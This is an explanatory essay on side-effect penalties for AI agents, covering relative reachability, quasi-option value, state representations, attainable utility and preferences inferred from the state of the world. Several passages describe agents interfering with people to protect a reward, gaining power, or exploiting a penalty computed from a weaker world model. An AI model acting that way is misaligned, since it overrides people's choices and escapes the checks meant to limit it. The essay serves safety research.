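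The reversibility reward worked only in Vase, the one world where the agent could cause a side effect but could also finish its task without any irreversible step. In Soko-coin, picking up a coin already forfeits the whole reward, so the agent loses nothing more by trapping the boxes. The baseline mattered only in Sushi, presumably because nothing moves in the other four worlds unless the agent moves it. The network prevented most of the damage but was less reliable than the exact method. With three boxes, where only the network version could run, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

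These are good results for the method, but they don't test the weights. Every experiment treated all states as equally likely goals. The only permanent changes anyone wanted were either the agent's rewarded task, such as collecting coins, or someone else's action, such as eating sushi, so no environment included anything like an unrequested cure.

### When chance decides

The equivalence with relative reachability and the guarantee against interference fail when the world is partly random. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%.

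Suppose the next task is certain to need the vase and delay does not reduce the reward. The agent gets the reward only if the vase survives both in its own world and in the reference agent's. If random events are independent in the two worlds and the agent does nothing, the probability that both vases survive is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 0.81. If the agent blocks the person's way, its own vase is safe and the probability rises to 0.9. It gains 0.09 by interfering, although nobody asked it to protect the vase.

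The researchers suggest comparing the agent with a reference world in which random events turn out the same way, so that the person stumbles in both worlds or in neither. The agent then gets 0.9 on average whether or not it interferes, and 0 if it breaks the vase. In a simulator, this means using the same random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random events. Outside a simulator, the agent would have to know whether the person would have stumbled. In the interview, Krakovna called this proposal not very satisfying and described the random case as open.

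### The value of waiting to find out

Economists had studied a similar question since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently examined choices such as whether to develop wild land when its value undeveloped is still unknown. They found that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues preservation if the decision-maker will learn more before having to choose. The omitted value became known as quasi-option value.

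An invented case shows how it works. A developer can alter a site now for a gain of 10, or alter it later for a gain of 8. Waiting will reveal whether the intact site is worth 20, which has a probability of 0.4, or nothing. If the developer waits, they will keep the site when it turns out to be worth 20 and alter it otherwise, so waiting is worth

$$0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 8 = 12.8$$

If the developer will learn nothing new by waiting, the later choice is between keeping the site, which is worth $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ on average, and altering it late, which is also worth 8. Waiting is then worth 8, and acting now is better. The difference of 4.8 between waiting with learning and waiting without it is the quasi-option value, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines as the value of learning given that one has waited.

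| Probability that the intact site is worth 20 | Waiting, with learning | Waiting, without learning | Acting now | Best choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 | act now |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 8 | 10 | act now |
| 0.4 | 12.8 | 8 | 10 | wait |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 12 | 10 | wait |

Waiting is better once the probability exceeds 1/6 with learning, or 1/2 without it. At a probability of 0, there is nothing to learn and waiting only loses 2, so acting now is right even though it is irreversible.

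People tend to get the second row wrong. The option is worth something there (1.2), but not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in an article by the economist A. M. Freeman, who had mistaken the value of the option, which is never negative, for the whole net benefit of preservation, which can be. They also quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out.

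Relative reachability with equal weights assigns the same penalty in every row of this table, because acting always makes the intact site unreachable and the loss for that state is always 1. Acting now earns 2 more than acting later, but it gives up a chance $p$ of gaining a further 12, the difference between 20 and 8. A penalty of $12p$ for losing the intact site would therefore lead the agent to the right choice in every row. The penalty has to reflect both how likely people are to want the state and how much better off they would be with it. The 2020 paper covers only the likelihood, because all its later tasks are worth 1 point. In the interview, Krakovna allowed for weights that reflect importance as well as likelihood.

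The economists' account also makes explicit the future-task reward's assumption that somebody will find out what is wanted in time to act on it. In the 2020 setup, the agent learns the new task as soon as it begins. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay brings no gain if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Sometimes people can get the information they need only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody knows whether a site holds enough oil until somebody drills a test well. The information gained by drilling strengthens the case for at least some development. They think the main uncertainty is more often about what nature is worth, which people can study without developing anything, for example by testing wild plants for medicinal uses. Relative reachability counts the options that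 a test well closes but has no term for the information gained by drilling it.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the economists' result for choices that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits grow in proportion to the amount developed. Later theorists argued that it often fails when people can choose any amount and benefits aren't proportional. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that these theorists mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the real exceptions are unusual. The dispute doesn't affect the choice between breaking a vase and going around it, which is all-or-nothing.

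There is little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which it justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more first was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. If the Costa Rican pattern is typical, a designer would gain more from learning what each state is worth than from refining the treatment of irreversibility.

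### Where the weights could come from

In the 2019 revision of the original paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a separate weight for each state, noting that people often value the reachability of some states much more than that of others. They suggested learning the weights from human feedback, by training a model to predict people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. The 2020 paper suggests learning the probabilities of later tasks in the same way. Both papers leave this as future work.

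If a robot has a known range of jobs, the weights can come from those jobs. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot plans each task while estimating the expected cost of later ones drawn from a given set. In one example, it has to put block A in a red region and then block B in a blue one. A planner that considers only the first task puts another block, F, in the blue region and later has to move it again. The anticipatory planner moves F straight to a white region, which has a slightly higher initial cost but avoids the extra move. Because it estimates costs, this method also distinguishes states that are easy to restore from those that are merely possible to restore, which reachability does not. But it needs a list of future tasks, and an assistant in a home or a hospital won't have a complete one.

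Krakovna was not sure that separate weights would be necessary, and thought it might be enough to define the penalty over features that matter to people and weight the resulting states equally. The patient is a counterexample. People care a great deal whether someone is ill or cured, so any good set of features will include that difference. But the features don't indicate which state people prefer, so equal weights penalize the cure as much as the broken vase.

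A learned weight may be 0 for a state that matters. The agent will then give up that state for any gain, and raising $\beta$ doesn't help because the penalty for losing the state is still 0. Human feedback is likely to produce such errors because it reflects only what people already know. For example, a wild plant whose medicinal use nobody has discovered would get a weight close to 0.

Suppose the site's developer takes the probability to be 0 when it is really 0.4. They act at once for 10 and forgo an average of 12.8, so they lose 2.8 on average. If the intact site would have been worth 20, they permanently lose 10. If they instead take the probability to be 0.4 when it is really 0, they lose 2, and the loss ends as soon as they learn the answer.

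As a precaution, the designer could give every state some minimum weight, but this also penalizes the loss of options nobody would miss. Suppose the designer spreads 1% of the total weight evenly over all states and bases the rest on the tasks people are known to want. The penalty for curing the patient is then 0.005, which even a small reward for the cure would outweigh at a moderate $\beta$. The penalty for smashing a vase that no known task involves is also 0.005, so a robot that can save 2 points by smashing it will do so unless $\beta$ is above 400. Raising the minimum increases both penalties by the same amount, because the evenly spread weight doesn't reflect which of the two lost options people would miss.

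## Whether the level of detail can be set without human preferences

A designer has to know something about what people want to weight lost states sensibly, but might hope to set the level of detail from the physics of the room or the agent's sensor data, without asking anyone what they value. In 2019, Krakovna and Alex Turner disagreed about whether this is possible, in an online discussion Turner had started about impact measures (the general name for penalties on side effects).

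### The coarsest representation that keeps every difference in value

Krakovna started from people's true reward function, an idealized rule that gives every microstate the value people place on it. A state representation is reward-compatible if it never merges microstates with different true values. Many representations are reward-compatible, including the one that keeps every microstate separate. Krakovna singled out the coarsest, which merges any microstates that people value equally.

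This rule gives sensible results in several of the earlier cases. It merges all ordinary arrangements of the air in a room, because nobody values one above another. It separates clean air from poisoned air even if they look the same on camera. It also merges the 99 patterns of a broken window, unless somebody prefers one of them.

The ordinary formula is still sensitive to any further detail. With the two states "vase whole" and "vase broken", the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2. Suppose a designer also records whether a whole vase is green or blue, and the agent can repaint it. Breaking the vase now makes two of three states unreachable, so the penalty rises to 2/3. Krakovna's remedy is to measure the reachability of sets of states and to take those sets from the coarsest representation. "A whole vase of either colour" is then a single target, and the penalty returns to 1/2. The penalty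 depends on which sets are used. Using every non-empty set would give 3/7 with the three finer states and 1/3 with the two coarser ones.

The rule doesn't require full knowledge of people's values, only of which microstates differ in value. A collector who loves a vase and a neighbour who finds it hideous therefore lead to the same two states. For the same reason, the rule doesn't distinguish improvement from damage, so it doesn't lower the penalty for the cure.

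Exact equality of value is too strict a test for practical use. If comfort depends smoothly on temperature, a room at 20.000 degrees has a slightly different value from one at 20.001, so the rule treats them as different states. A tolerance helps, but somebody still has to decide where to divide the scale into groups. If states within 0.1 degrees of each other count as the same, 20.00 matches 20.09 and 20.09 matches 20.18, but 20.00 doesn't match 20.18.

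People also differ in what they care about. If twenty people each care about one yes-or-no detail that matters to nobody else, the coarsest representation that captures all twenty details has $2^{20}$ states, or about a million.

### A sound pipe and a cracked one

Two states can have the same value today and lead to different futures. Suppose the gas pipe in a house is either sound or cracked. While the gas is off, the house is equally pleasant to live in either way, so people's reward function may give both states the same value. Krakovna's rule then merges them into one state, even though turning on the gas and lighting the stove would blow up the house only if the pipe is cracked.

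An agent that can light stoves but can't repair pipes can reach "dinner cooked" from only one of the two states merged into "house in order". The reachability of "dinner cooked" from "house in order" is therefore 1 or 0, depending on a detail that the representation has discarded, so $R$ has no single value.

The problem is familiar in reinforcement learning. Allen, Parikh and Konidaris explain in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of moving from one merged state to another can depend on how the agent has behaved so far. The merged world may then no longer be a Markov decision process, as the reachability formula assumes it is. An agent that estimates $R$ from experience will put the reachability of dinner at 0.99 if it has cracked one pipe in a hundred, and at 0.5 if it has cracked half of them. In both cases it can crack another pipe without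 penalty, because its merged state is still "house in order".

A designer could compare total future value instead of today's value. This separates the two pipes, since a house likely to explode is worth less. But a house with a cracked pipe and a house with a rotten staircase might have the same expected future loss. The rule would then treat them as the same state, even though a plumber can help only with the first.

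The representation therefore has to preserve the world's dynamics as well as its values. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same reward and, for every action, the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Although this definition refers to itself, one can find the groups step by step in a finite world.

1. Put states in the same group if they have the same value today.
2. If some action leads two members of a group to different groups, or to the same groups with different probabilities, split them up.
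3. Repeat the second step until nothing more splits.

In the example, the first step groups the intact and cracked pipes together. The second separates them, because lighting the stove leads to dinner if the pipe is intact and an explosion if it is cracked. The green and blue vases stay together as long as nothing people value depends on the colour. The result is the coarsest representation that preserves both values and dynamics.

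Bisimulation fixes the rule in environments that aren't chaotic, but in chaotic ones it restores much of the detail the rule was meant to remove. For example, two arrangements of air molecules may lead to different weather next month. If rain matters to anyone, they aren't bisimilar, so the procedure splits them. The designer can stop splitting states when the difference is too small or too far in the future to matter, but has to choose those thresholds.

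The procedure also needs a reward function to start from. Without one, the first step puts every state into a single group, which never splits because every action leads back to it. Allen and colleagues describe the same failure in machine learning. A system that learns a representation only by predicting its own next state can map every observation to zero, which makes prediction easy but the representation useless. Learning to predict rewards as well solves this in principle, but Allen and colleagues say it fails in practice if rewards are rare or if the system has to learn the representation without knowing the reward function.

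A designer who needs a side-effect penalty is in a similar position, because the only reward function available is the one for the task. A robot carrying a box past a vase receives the same reward whether the vase is whole or broken. Bisimulation based on the task reward would therefore merge the two states, and the penalty would ignore the vase. Bisimulation would separate them only if the reward function already included the vase, and a designer who had people's true reward function could give it to the robot directly.

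### A bucket of water

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that no measure of irreversibility can avoid this dependence on preferences. In his example, a robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. At the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool.

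Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people care about. If they care about the rough quantity of water, it can refill the bucket from the pool. If the salts were carefully balanced for an industrial process, restoring them is difficult and takes a lot of work. If this was the last bath water of somebody's late husband, the robot would need to recover the original molecules, which it can't do. The table shows the loss for the state "bucket as it was" at $\gamma_r = 0.99$, using invented repair times.

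| What has to be the same | Steps to restore it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| quantity of water | 1 | 0.01 |
| balance of salts | 100 | 0.63 |
| the molecules themselves | impossible | 1 |

Armstrong argues that almost every action does irreparable harm according to some conceivable set of preferences, so a robot that avoids all such harm can't act. A robot that never kicks any bucket, in order to be safe, would also sometimes be wrong not to, for instance when the water in the bucket is worthless and speed matters. A useful measure has to distinguish cases where the kick is forbidden, allowed and required, and Armstrong saw no way to do this without human preferences.

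Krakovna suggested that the designer could lower the weight on the whole penalty when the task is urgent, for example when there is a fire at the far end of the pool. This adjustment can't distinguish the widow's bucket from an ordinary one when the task is the same. Krakovna also suggested giving more weight to particular states, perhaps by inferring their importance from how people have arranged their surroundings. This can distinguish the two buckets, but it relies on information about preferences, as Krakovna accepted.

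Another proposal was to look for high-level features that people seem to care about in a simple way, and penalize only irreversible changes to them. This would probably pick out the quantity of water, and perhaps the salts if the agent had watched a factory at work. It would probably miss the bath water, because hardly anyone treats the identity of water molecules as important. The proposal also uses preference information, since the agent learns the features by watching what people try to achieve.

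The most ambitious reply was an attempt to do without preferences altogether. Under it, a difference counts only if it has large, predictable consequences. The contents of the bucket matter if slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode, but not if the water will end up in a swimming pool. On this view a good description of the world is one that helps to predict the future. The average speed of the sand in a shaken box is a good description, and a scrambled code computed from the position of every grain is a bad one. An action is reversible if a second action could restore everything in the good descriptions.

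This approach handles chaos well. A robot may shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the new order will have some huge effect, because it can't predict that effect. It may also stir the air without accounting for hurricanes that might result. But if it works out exactly how to twitch its elbow to cause a hurricane, the consequence is large and predictable, so it counts. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Krakovna about almost the same pair of cases and wondered what could distinguish them except that people care about one and not the other. Predictability is a plausible answer, provided that the penalty uses the same model of the world as the agent's planning. If the penalty used a weaker model, the agent could cause hurricanes on purpose without being penalized.

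Predictability doesn't determine how large a consequence is. The proposal suggested measuring size by the amount of energy involved. Boiling a litre of water takes about four times as much energy as burning a one-page will releases, but few heirs would consider boiling the water the larger consequence. Armstrong's own objection was that people sometimes group together things that are physically different and sometimes distinguish things that are physically alike. Someone who needs a liquid of any kind will accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, although the two are physically very different. The widow won't accept other water, although no useful prediction distinguishes it from the original.

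A complete physical description would distinguish the widow's bucket from an ordinary one, because her attachment is a physical fact, stored in her brain and visible in how she treats the bucket. But an agent that uses this fact is using information about what she wants. If the description covers only the bucket and the pool, the two cases are identical, and any measure based on that description has to treat them alike.

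### Goals instead of states

Turner thought that the argument about representations started from the wrong question. His alternative, attainable utility (AU), replaces states with goals. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could still do at each goal in some collection:

$$d_{AU}(a) = \sum_{u} w_u\,\bigl|\,Q_u(h,a) - Q_u(h,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

Here $u$ is a reward function standing for one goal, $w_u$ is its weight, $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_u(h,a)$ is a Q-value, a reinforcement learning term that Filan explains in the 2021 AXRP interview with Turner as how well you can achieve your goal if you take a given action. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

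In an example from Turner, an agent stands next to a bucket of red paint and a closet with a one-way door. The four goals have equal weight: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being outside it. If the agent knocks over the paint, it can no longer have an unpainted floor, so the penalty is 1/4. If it enters the closet, it can no longer paint the floor or be outside, so the penalty is 1/2.

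Relative reachability over the four combinations of floor and position gives 1/2 for the paint and 3/4 for the closet. The order is the same because relative reachability resembles AU with one goal for each state, namely reaching it. Unlike AU, relative reachability ignores gains.

Turner nevertheless considered relative reachability and attainable utility (AU) fundamentally different. To use relative reachability in the real world, a designer needs a list of world states, a way to infer the current state from observations, a measure of how different two states are, and a set of weights. The method may also fail if the agent learns better physics and changes its idea of what the world contains. AU needs only a model that predicts observations, because a goal, such as seeing as much blue as possible, can refer to observations directly.

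A second example of Turner's shows why this might matter. Someone in a room has one chance to paint part of a wall yellow, and can't remove the paint in any reasonable time. They can also ravage the surrounding environment, now or later. The wall and the environment each have two possible conditions, so there are four states. If they don't paint now, they can reach only the two states with an unpainted wall. Painting makes both of these unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Ravaging the environment makes one of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/4. Relative reachability therefore penalizes painting the wall more than ravaging the environment, even though most of the person's goals depend on the environment and hardly any on the paint.

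Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, replied that relative reachability can get the same advantage by using separate features. If the targets are "wall unpainted", "wall yellow", "environment intact" and "environment ruined", each action makes one of the four unreachable, so each penalty is 1/4. This removes the perverse ranking, but a designer still has to add weights, or more features of the environment, to penalize ruining the environment more than painting the wall.

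In the forum post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argued that researchers go wrong by asking how different two world states are. According to the theory behind AU, an event matters to someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. This requires a physical change, but most physical changes don't affect that ability.

This seems to explain why people mind a broken vase, but it doesn't remove the problem of representation. The notes to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* add that the description of the world can't be a single state, and that any description will do as long as it can represent what you care about. This requirement is very close to Krakovna's condition of reward compatibility.

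Krakovna concluded that AU and relative reachability over sets each give the same penalty at every finer level of detail if the designer defines their goals or sets over the coarsest reward-compatible representation. A goal of having a vase in the room, for example, gives the same score to green and blue vases. But a designer who doesn't know the true reward function can't tell whether a representation is reward-compatible, so either measure may penalize kicking a worthless bucket as much as kicking a precious one.

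### What random goals can detect

Turner's strongest claim for AU was that the content of the goals might hardly matter. He expected even random goals to work for a sufficiently advanced agent. Resources, freedom of action and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a change in the agent's power would show up whatever the goals were. He also considered using just one goal, which gives the agent one point for being switched on.

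Krakovna expected most random goals to concern specific arrangements of air molecules. The effect of this can be calculated in a simple case where each random goal gives every final state an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ such scores averages $n/(n+1)$. The table gives the expected fall in the agent's best score when it breaks the vase.

| Detail in the description | Expected fall |
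|---|---|
| only whole or broken | 0.17 |
| a whole vase can have any of 99 colours, which the agent can choose | 0.49 |
| whole or broken, each with 100 arrangements of air, which chance chooses | 0.016 |

In the first row, the agent can choose the better of two scores before breaking the vase, which averages 2/3. Afterwards it has to take the score for the broken vase, which averages 1/2. In the second row, breaking the vase gives up a choice among 100 states. In the third row, the scores for the intact and broken vase are each averaged over 100 arrangements, so they are nearly equal and breaking the vase makes little difference. Random goals are therefore as sensitive to the level of detail as relative reachability is.

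Turner answered that the real-world version of AU scores observations, so the positions of air molecules that the agent can't perceive would have no influence. This helps with the air molecules, but camera noise can cause the same problem. A random function of a million pixels depends mostly on detail that nobody cares about. The choice of sensors and of functions on their output now sets the level of detail, as the choice of states did before.

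The earlier example with 40 histories can show the effect of random goals. The agent can still reach 13 histories whether it first waits, scratches the floor or smashes the vase. Now suppose that each goal gives every history a random score, and that the agent has two more possible first actions. One switches the agent off, which leaves a single history. The other gives it nine options instead of three at each of the two remaining steps, which leaves 91 histories. The expected AU penalties, compared with waiting, are as follows.

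| First action | Histories it leaves | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| scratch the floor | 13 | 0.07 |
| smash the vase | 13 | 0.07 |
| switch itself off | 1 | 0.44 |
| gain more options | 91 | 0.06 |

Switching off gets a clearly different penalty from scratching or smashing, which supports Turner's view that random goals can be used to detect a change in power without any knowledge of vases. But scratching and smashing get the same penalty, and this supports Krakovna's view that random goals can't be used to distinguish a precious object from a worthless detail.

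The last row is awkward for Turner because a large gain in power gets about the same penalty as a scratch. With 13 histories to choose from, the agent can already expect a best score of 0.93, so extra options add little. If very high scores were rare but possible, the gain would stand out more, so the result depends on how the designer draws the random goals. Turner's full proposal gives more weight to goals that a short computer program can express. Some short programs may track things people care about, but nothing guarantees that one tracks the widow's bath water.

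These results fit the two researchers' different purposes. Turner mainly wanted to stop an advanced agent from taking power away from people, and the vase is a distraction from that aim. A designer who wants a household robot to avoid breaking the vase can't rely on random goals.

### How much information about people is enough

By 2021, Krakovna thought that a useful value-agnostic measure, one defined without any information about what people want, was probably impossible. In the AXRP interview, she credited the point to Shah, who had argued that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful work.

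In an imagined case from the same debate, people care deeply that no machine should ever beat them at the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that did, would then have been a catastrophe. But its physical effects were tiny, so a measure strict enough to prevent them would also prevent almost everything else. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that whether something is a catastrophe doesn't depend only on its physical effects.

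Turner wanted a value-agnostic measure because designers need an impact penalty most when the agent has learned the wrong values. If the penalty relies on those same values, both may fail together. riceissa, commenting on Turner's post, argued that an agent needs a detailed understanding of people's values and concepts to judge whether an action matters to them, and that once designers can provide that understanding, it is unclear what AU adds.

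Matthew Barnett replied to riceissa that a penalty based on slightly wrong goals may still work, whereas an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong reward function may do something terrible because it pushes the error as far as it can. He cited experiments by Turner and colleagues in which an agent with the AU penalty tended to keep the ability to achieve the correct goal even when the penalty didn't include that goal.

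Partial information about preferences could plausibly be enough to set the level of detail, because different goals often depend on the same things. An agent that protects the ability to put flowers in a vase, sell it and photograph it will also protect the vase for someone who wants it as a memento. But hardly any common goal depends on particular molecules of bath water, so a sample of common goals won't protect them. Partial information should therefore be enough for things that many people use in different ways, but much less reliable for things that only one person values.

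Armstrong, who had used the bucket example to argue against value-agnostic measures, also thought that partial information about human preferences could be enough. People with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect, so the agent needs only the part of their values that they share. In terms of Krakovna's rule, they can agree on which differences matter while disagreeing on which side is better. Learning this shared part involves less than learning a complete reward function, but it is enough only for choosing the states, and setting the weights requires more information.

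Krakovna wasn't certain that learning even this much would be easier than learning human values in general. She saw another advantage in having a separate part of the reward function that explicitly covers low impact, because people can examine it by itself even if it is also learned from human preferences. This seems worth having, since a wrong category in a list of protected features is easier to spot than an error spread through a single learned reward.

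Turner suggested, with low confidence, that a measure might have any two of three properties: it allows large effects, it needs no chosen description of the world, and it assumes almost nothing about values. AU was his example of a measure that does not allow large effects. This is a reasonable summary of the trade-off, although the second and third properties may be hard to separate, because choosing a description of the bucket already involves deciding whether the molecules matter.

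Aronowitz (2024) gives a philosophical argument for that last point in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. She argues that the way people divide up possibilities is itself part of what they value. In her example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish religious law but is now an atheist. When she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy instead, she might have eaten something else. Her old values are still present in how she divides up her options, even though she has rejected them.

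A designer who copies people's categories will therefore also copy some of their values, including ones they no longer hold. The categories can also leave out distinctions that a group has learned to ignore. Aronowitz discusses the philosopher Charles Mills's account of white ignorance, in which people stay ignorant of others' history and circumstances by not paying attention to them. An agent that used that group's categories couldn't be penalized for harm that the categories don't distinguish.

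### Whether different agents would draw the same lines

If every capable agent ended up with the same concepts, the designer might not have to choose the level of detail. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world has convenient summaries and that many kinds of mind will discover them. His standard example is a gas. Chaotic collisions soon destroy almost all usable information about individual molecules. After that, only the energy, volume and number of particles can help an observer, human or alien, predict the gas's later motion.

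Wentworth has made the idea more precise with two conditions on a summary. Once one knows the summary, learning about one part of the system should add almost no information about the other parts, and one should be able to recover the summary from any single part. He has proved that summaries that meet these conditions translate between agents with different models of the same data. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the things people care about generally have such summaries.

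Research on neural networks offers suggestive evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Critics reply that the networks learn from photographs and text that people made at a human scale, with human instruments, so they may be converging on a human view of the world. That would still be useful for a side-effect penalty, because the aim is to match human categories. It would be less useful if an agent trained on other data, or one far more capable than people, no longer shared those categories.

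The critics also question the example of the gas. To summarize a gas by its energy and volume, a physicist must choose which large-scale quantities to track and assume something about how the universe began. Both choices serve people's purposes extremely well, but someone with other purposes and finer instruments might choose differently.

No single division of the world can suit every goal. Suppose an agent sees the whole situation but must choose its action based only on a message that can take $k$ values. For any division of the possible situations into $k$ groups, we can assign a different action to each group and define a goal that gives one point whenever the action matches the group. That division is then the best one for this goal, however strange it looks. Agents can therefore converge on the same division only if their goals have something in common.

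Aronowitz gives a more natural example with three robots in the same hedge mazes. The robot that finds its way out needs little more than a floor plan. The one that trims the hedges needs their length and height, and the one that clears the paths needs the position and weight of each obstacle. One could guess which robot had which job from the three state spaces alone.

In the cases from earlier, natural summaries would help with some kinds of detail and not others. They would merge ordinary arrangements of the air, so a robot could cross the room without a large penalty. They would keep poisonous gas separate from clean air, because the gas has lasting and predictable effects. But they would also keep the pattern of cracks in a broken window, because today's pattern predicts next year's very well, and any agent interested in prediction therefore has a reason to record it. With 99 permanent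 patterns, breaking the window would still have a penalty of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the vase. The widow's bath water would be grouped with any other water containing the same salts, so the robot could replace it with tap water and added minerals.

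## Representations learned from data

A designer who can't derive the right level of detail from physics can try having the agent learn it. In the published experiments on relative reachability, the agent already used the moves it had made to learn which states it could reach, so the penalty couldn't account for the loss of a state the agent had never visited.

### Reachability from experience

In the 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues initially set $R(x;y)$ to 1 if $x$ and $y$ were the same state and to 0 otherwise, so every state counted as unreachable from every other. Whenever the agent moved from state $a$ to state $b$, it gained a route from $x$ to $y$ if it already had routes from $x$ to $a$ and from $b$ to $y$.

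A state that the agent has never visited has an estimated reachability of 0 from every other state, including the baseline. The penalty counts only drops in reachability, and an estimate of 0 can't drop. If a robot has never opened a particular cupboard and then jams its door permanently, it can no longer reach any state in which the cupboard is open, but the penalty is 0.

The estimates can also overstate irreversibility. The first time a robot steps from one cell to the next, it has no known route back, so the step counts as irreversible until the robot has stepped back. Similarly, a broken vase that the robot could repair counts as lost until the robot has repaired one.

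A third error comes from chance, because the update assumes a deterministic world. Suppose the robot gets a single attempt at a repair that works one time in a hundred. If the repair succeeds once during training, the estimated reachability of the intact vase becomes 1 (with $\gamma_r = 1$) instead of the true 0.01, and breaking the vase has no penalty from then on.

In a deterministic gridworld, few such errors remain after 10,000 episodes of practice. But a world with a billion states has $10^{18}$ pairs, and no agent will try more than a tiny fraction of the routes between them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states. For example, the agent could learn a separate policy for reaching each of several distinct states.

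The choice of sample then influences which changes are penalized, much as a state representation does. In the earlier example of a room with a vase and a window, the window can break in 99 patterns and any pattern can become any other. Only 2 of the 200 states have an intact window. If the designer draws ten states at random, the sample has about a 10% chance of including either of them. In the other 90% of cases, the agent can break the window without any penalty. If the sample includes an intact window, the penalty is usually 0.1. Averaged over many samples, the penalty is 0.01, as it was for the full set of states, but any one agent's penalty is computed from a single sample.

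If the sample comes from the agent's own experience, the penalty depends on how the agent explores. If an agent explores at random and usually breaks the vase a tenth of the way through an episode, the vase is intact in about 10% of the states it meets, so the penalty for breaking it would be about 0.1 instead of 0.5. A more careful agent would meet more states with an intact vase and so incur a larger penalty for the same damage. Choosing states that are distinct from each other still requires the designer to pick a measure of distinctness. Under a measure based on pixels, a change in the lighting would count as larger than a crack in a vase.

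### Objects and permitted changes

TurnTrout's whitelisting penalty tracks objects instead of whole states. For each object, the agent keeps a probability for every class it might belong to. The agent learns which changes are acceptable from examples, such as videos of other agents making them. If an object's probabilities shift in any other way, the agent loses points in proportion to the probability that moved. For example, if the agent was 95% sure an object was a vase and is now 95% sure it is shards, 0.9 of the probability has moved.

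In the gridworld tests, the simulation supplied the classes, but TurnTrout also outlined a version in which the agent learns its own description of objects. A network maps each object to a point in a latent space of learned features, where similar objects should lie close together. Each permitted change becomes a pair of points representing the object before and after the change. The penalty for a new change is its distance from the nearest permitted pair.

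What the agent may break then depends on how the network arranges the points. Suppose the latent space is a line and the agent has permission to break eggs, with a whole egg at 0 and a broken one at 1. One network puts a whole vase at 0.3 and a broken one at 1.2. If the penalty for breaking the vase is the distance between the two whole objects plus the distance between the two broken ones, it is 0.5. Another network puts the whole vase at 5 and the broken one at 6, which gives a penalty of 10. The first network might place eggs and vases close together only because both are pale and rounded. TurnTrout thought it reasonable to expect nearby points to correspond to similar objects, but said that this needed more investigation.

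Whitelisting also misses damage that leaves an object in the same class. In TurnTrout's example, an agent can wipe a hard drive with powerful magnets without any penalty, because the object is still a hard drive.

### What people have already arranged

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that Krakovna cited for learning what to leave alone. The algorithm receives a single state of the world, the robot's starting state. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some time, and infers the preferences that would best explain that state.

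The reward Alice is pursuing is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta^{T} f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ their weights. The probability of the observed state $s_0$ is a sum over all the histories that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories } \tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

In this model, Alice usually takes the actions that best serve her preferences, but sometimes makes mistakes. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ step by step to make the observed state as probable as possible. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

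An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she can cross the room by three equally short routes, two of which would break the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would survive one crossing with probability 1/3. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. After five crossings, an intact vase is about $3^5$, or 243, times as likely if she cares. But if none of her routes goes near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares, so its condition isn't evidence of her preferences.

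Shah and colleagues compared the method with relative reachability, using the inaction baseline and no discounting, in a set of gridworlds.

| World | Specified reward alone | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| vase on the shortest path | broke it | spared it | spared it |
| moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | broke it | spared it | spared it |
| apple trees and a basket, no specified task | no useful behaviour | left the apples | picked the apples |
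| train that needs a new battery, reward includes running it | supplied the battery | supplied it only if the penalty was small | supplied the battery |
| the same train, reward leaves it out | let it stop | let it stop | supplied the battery |
| vase far from any route Alice would take | broke it | spared it | broke it |

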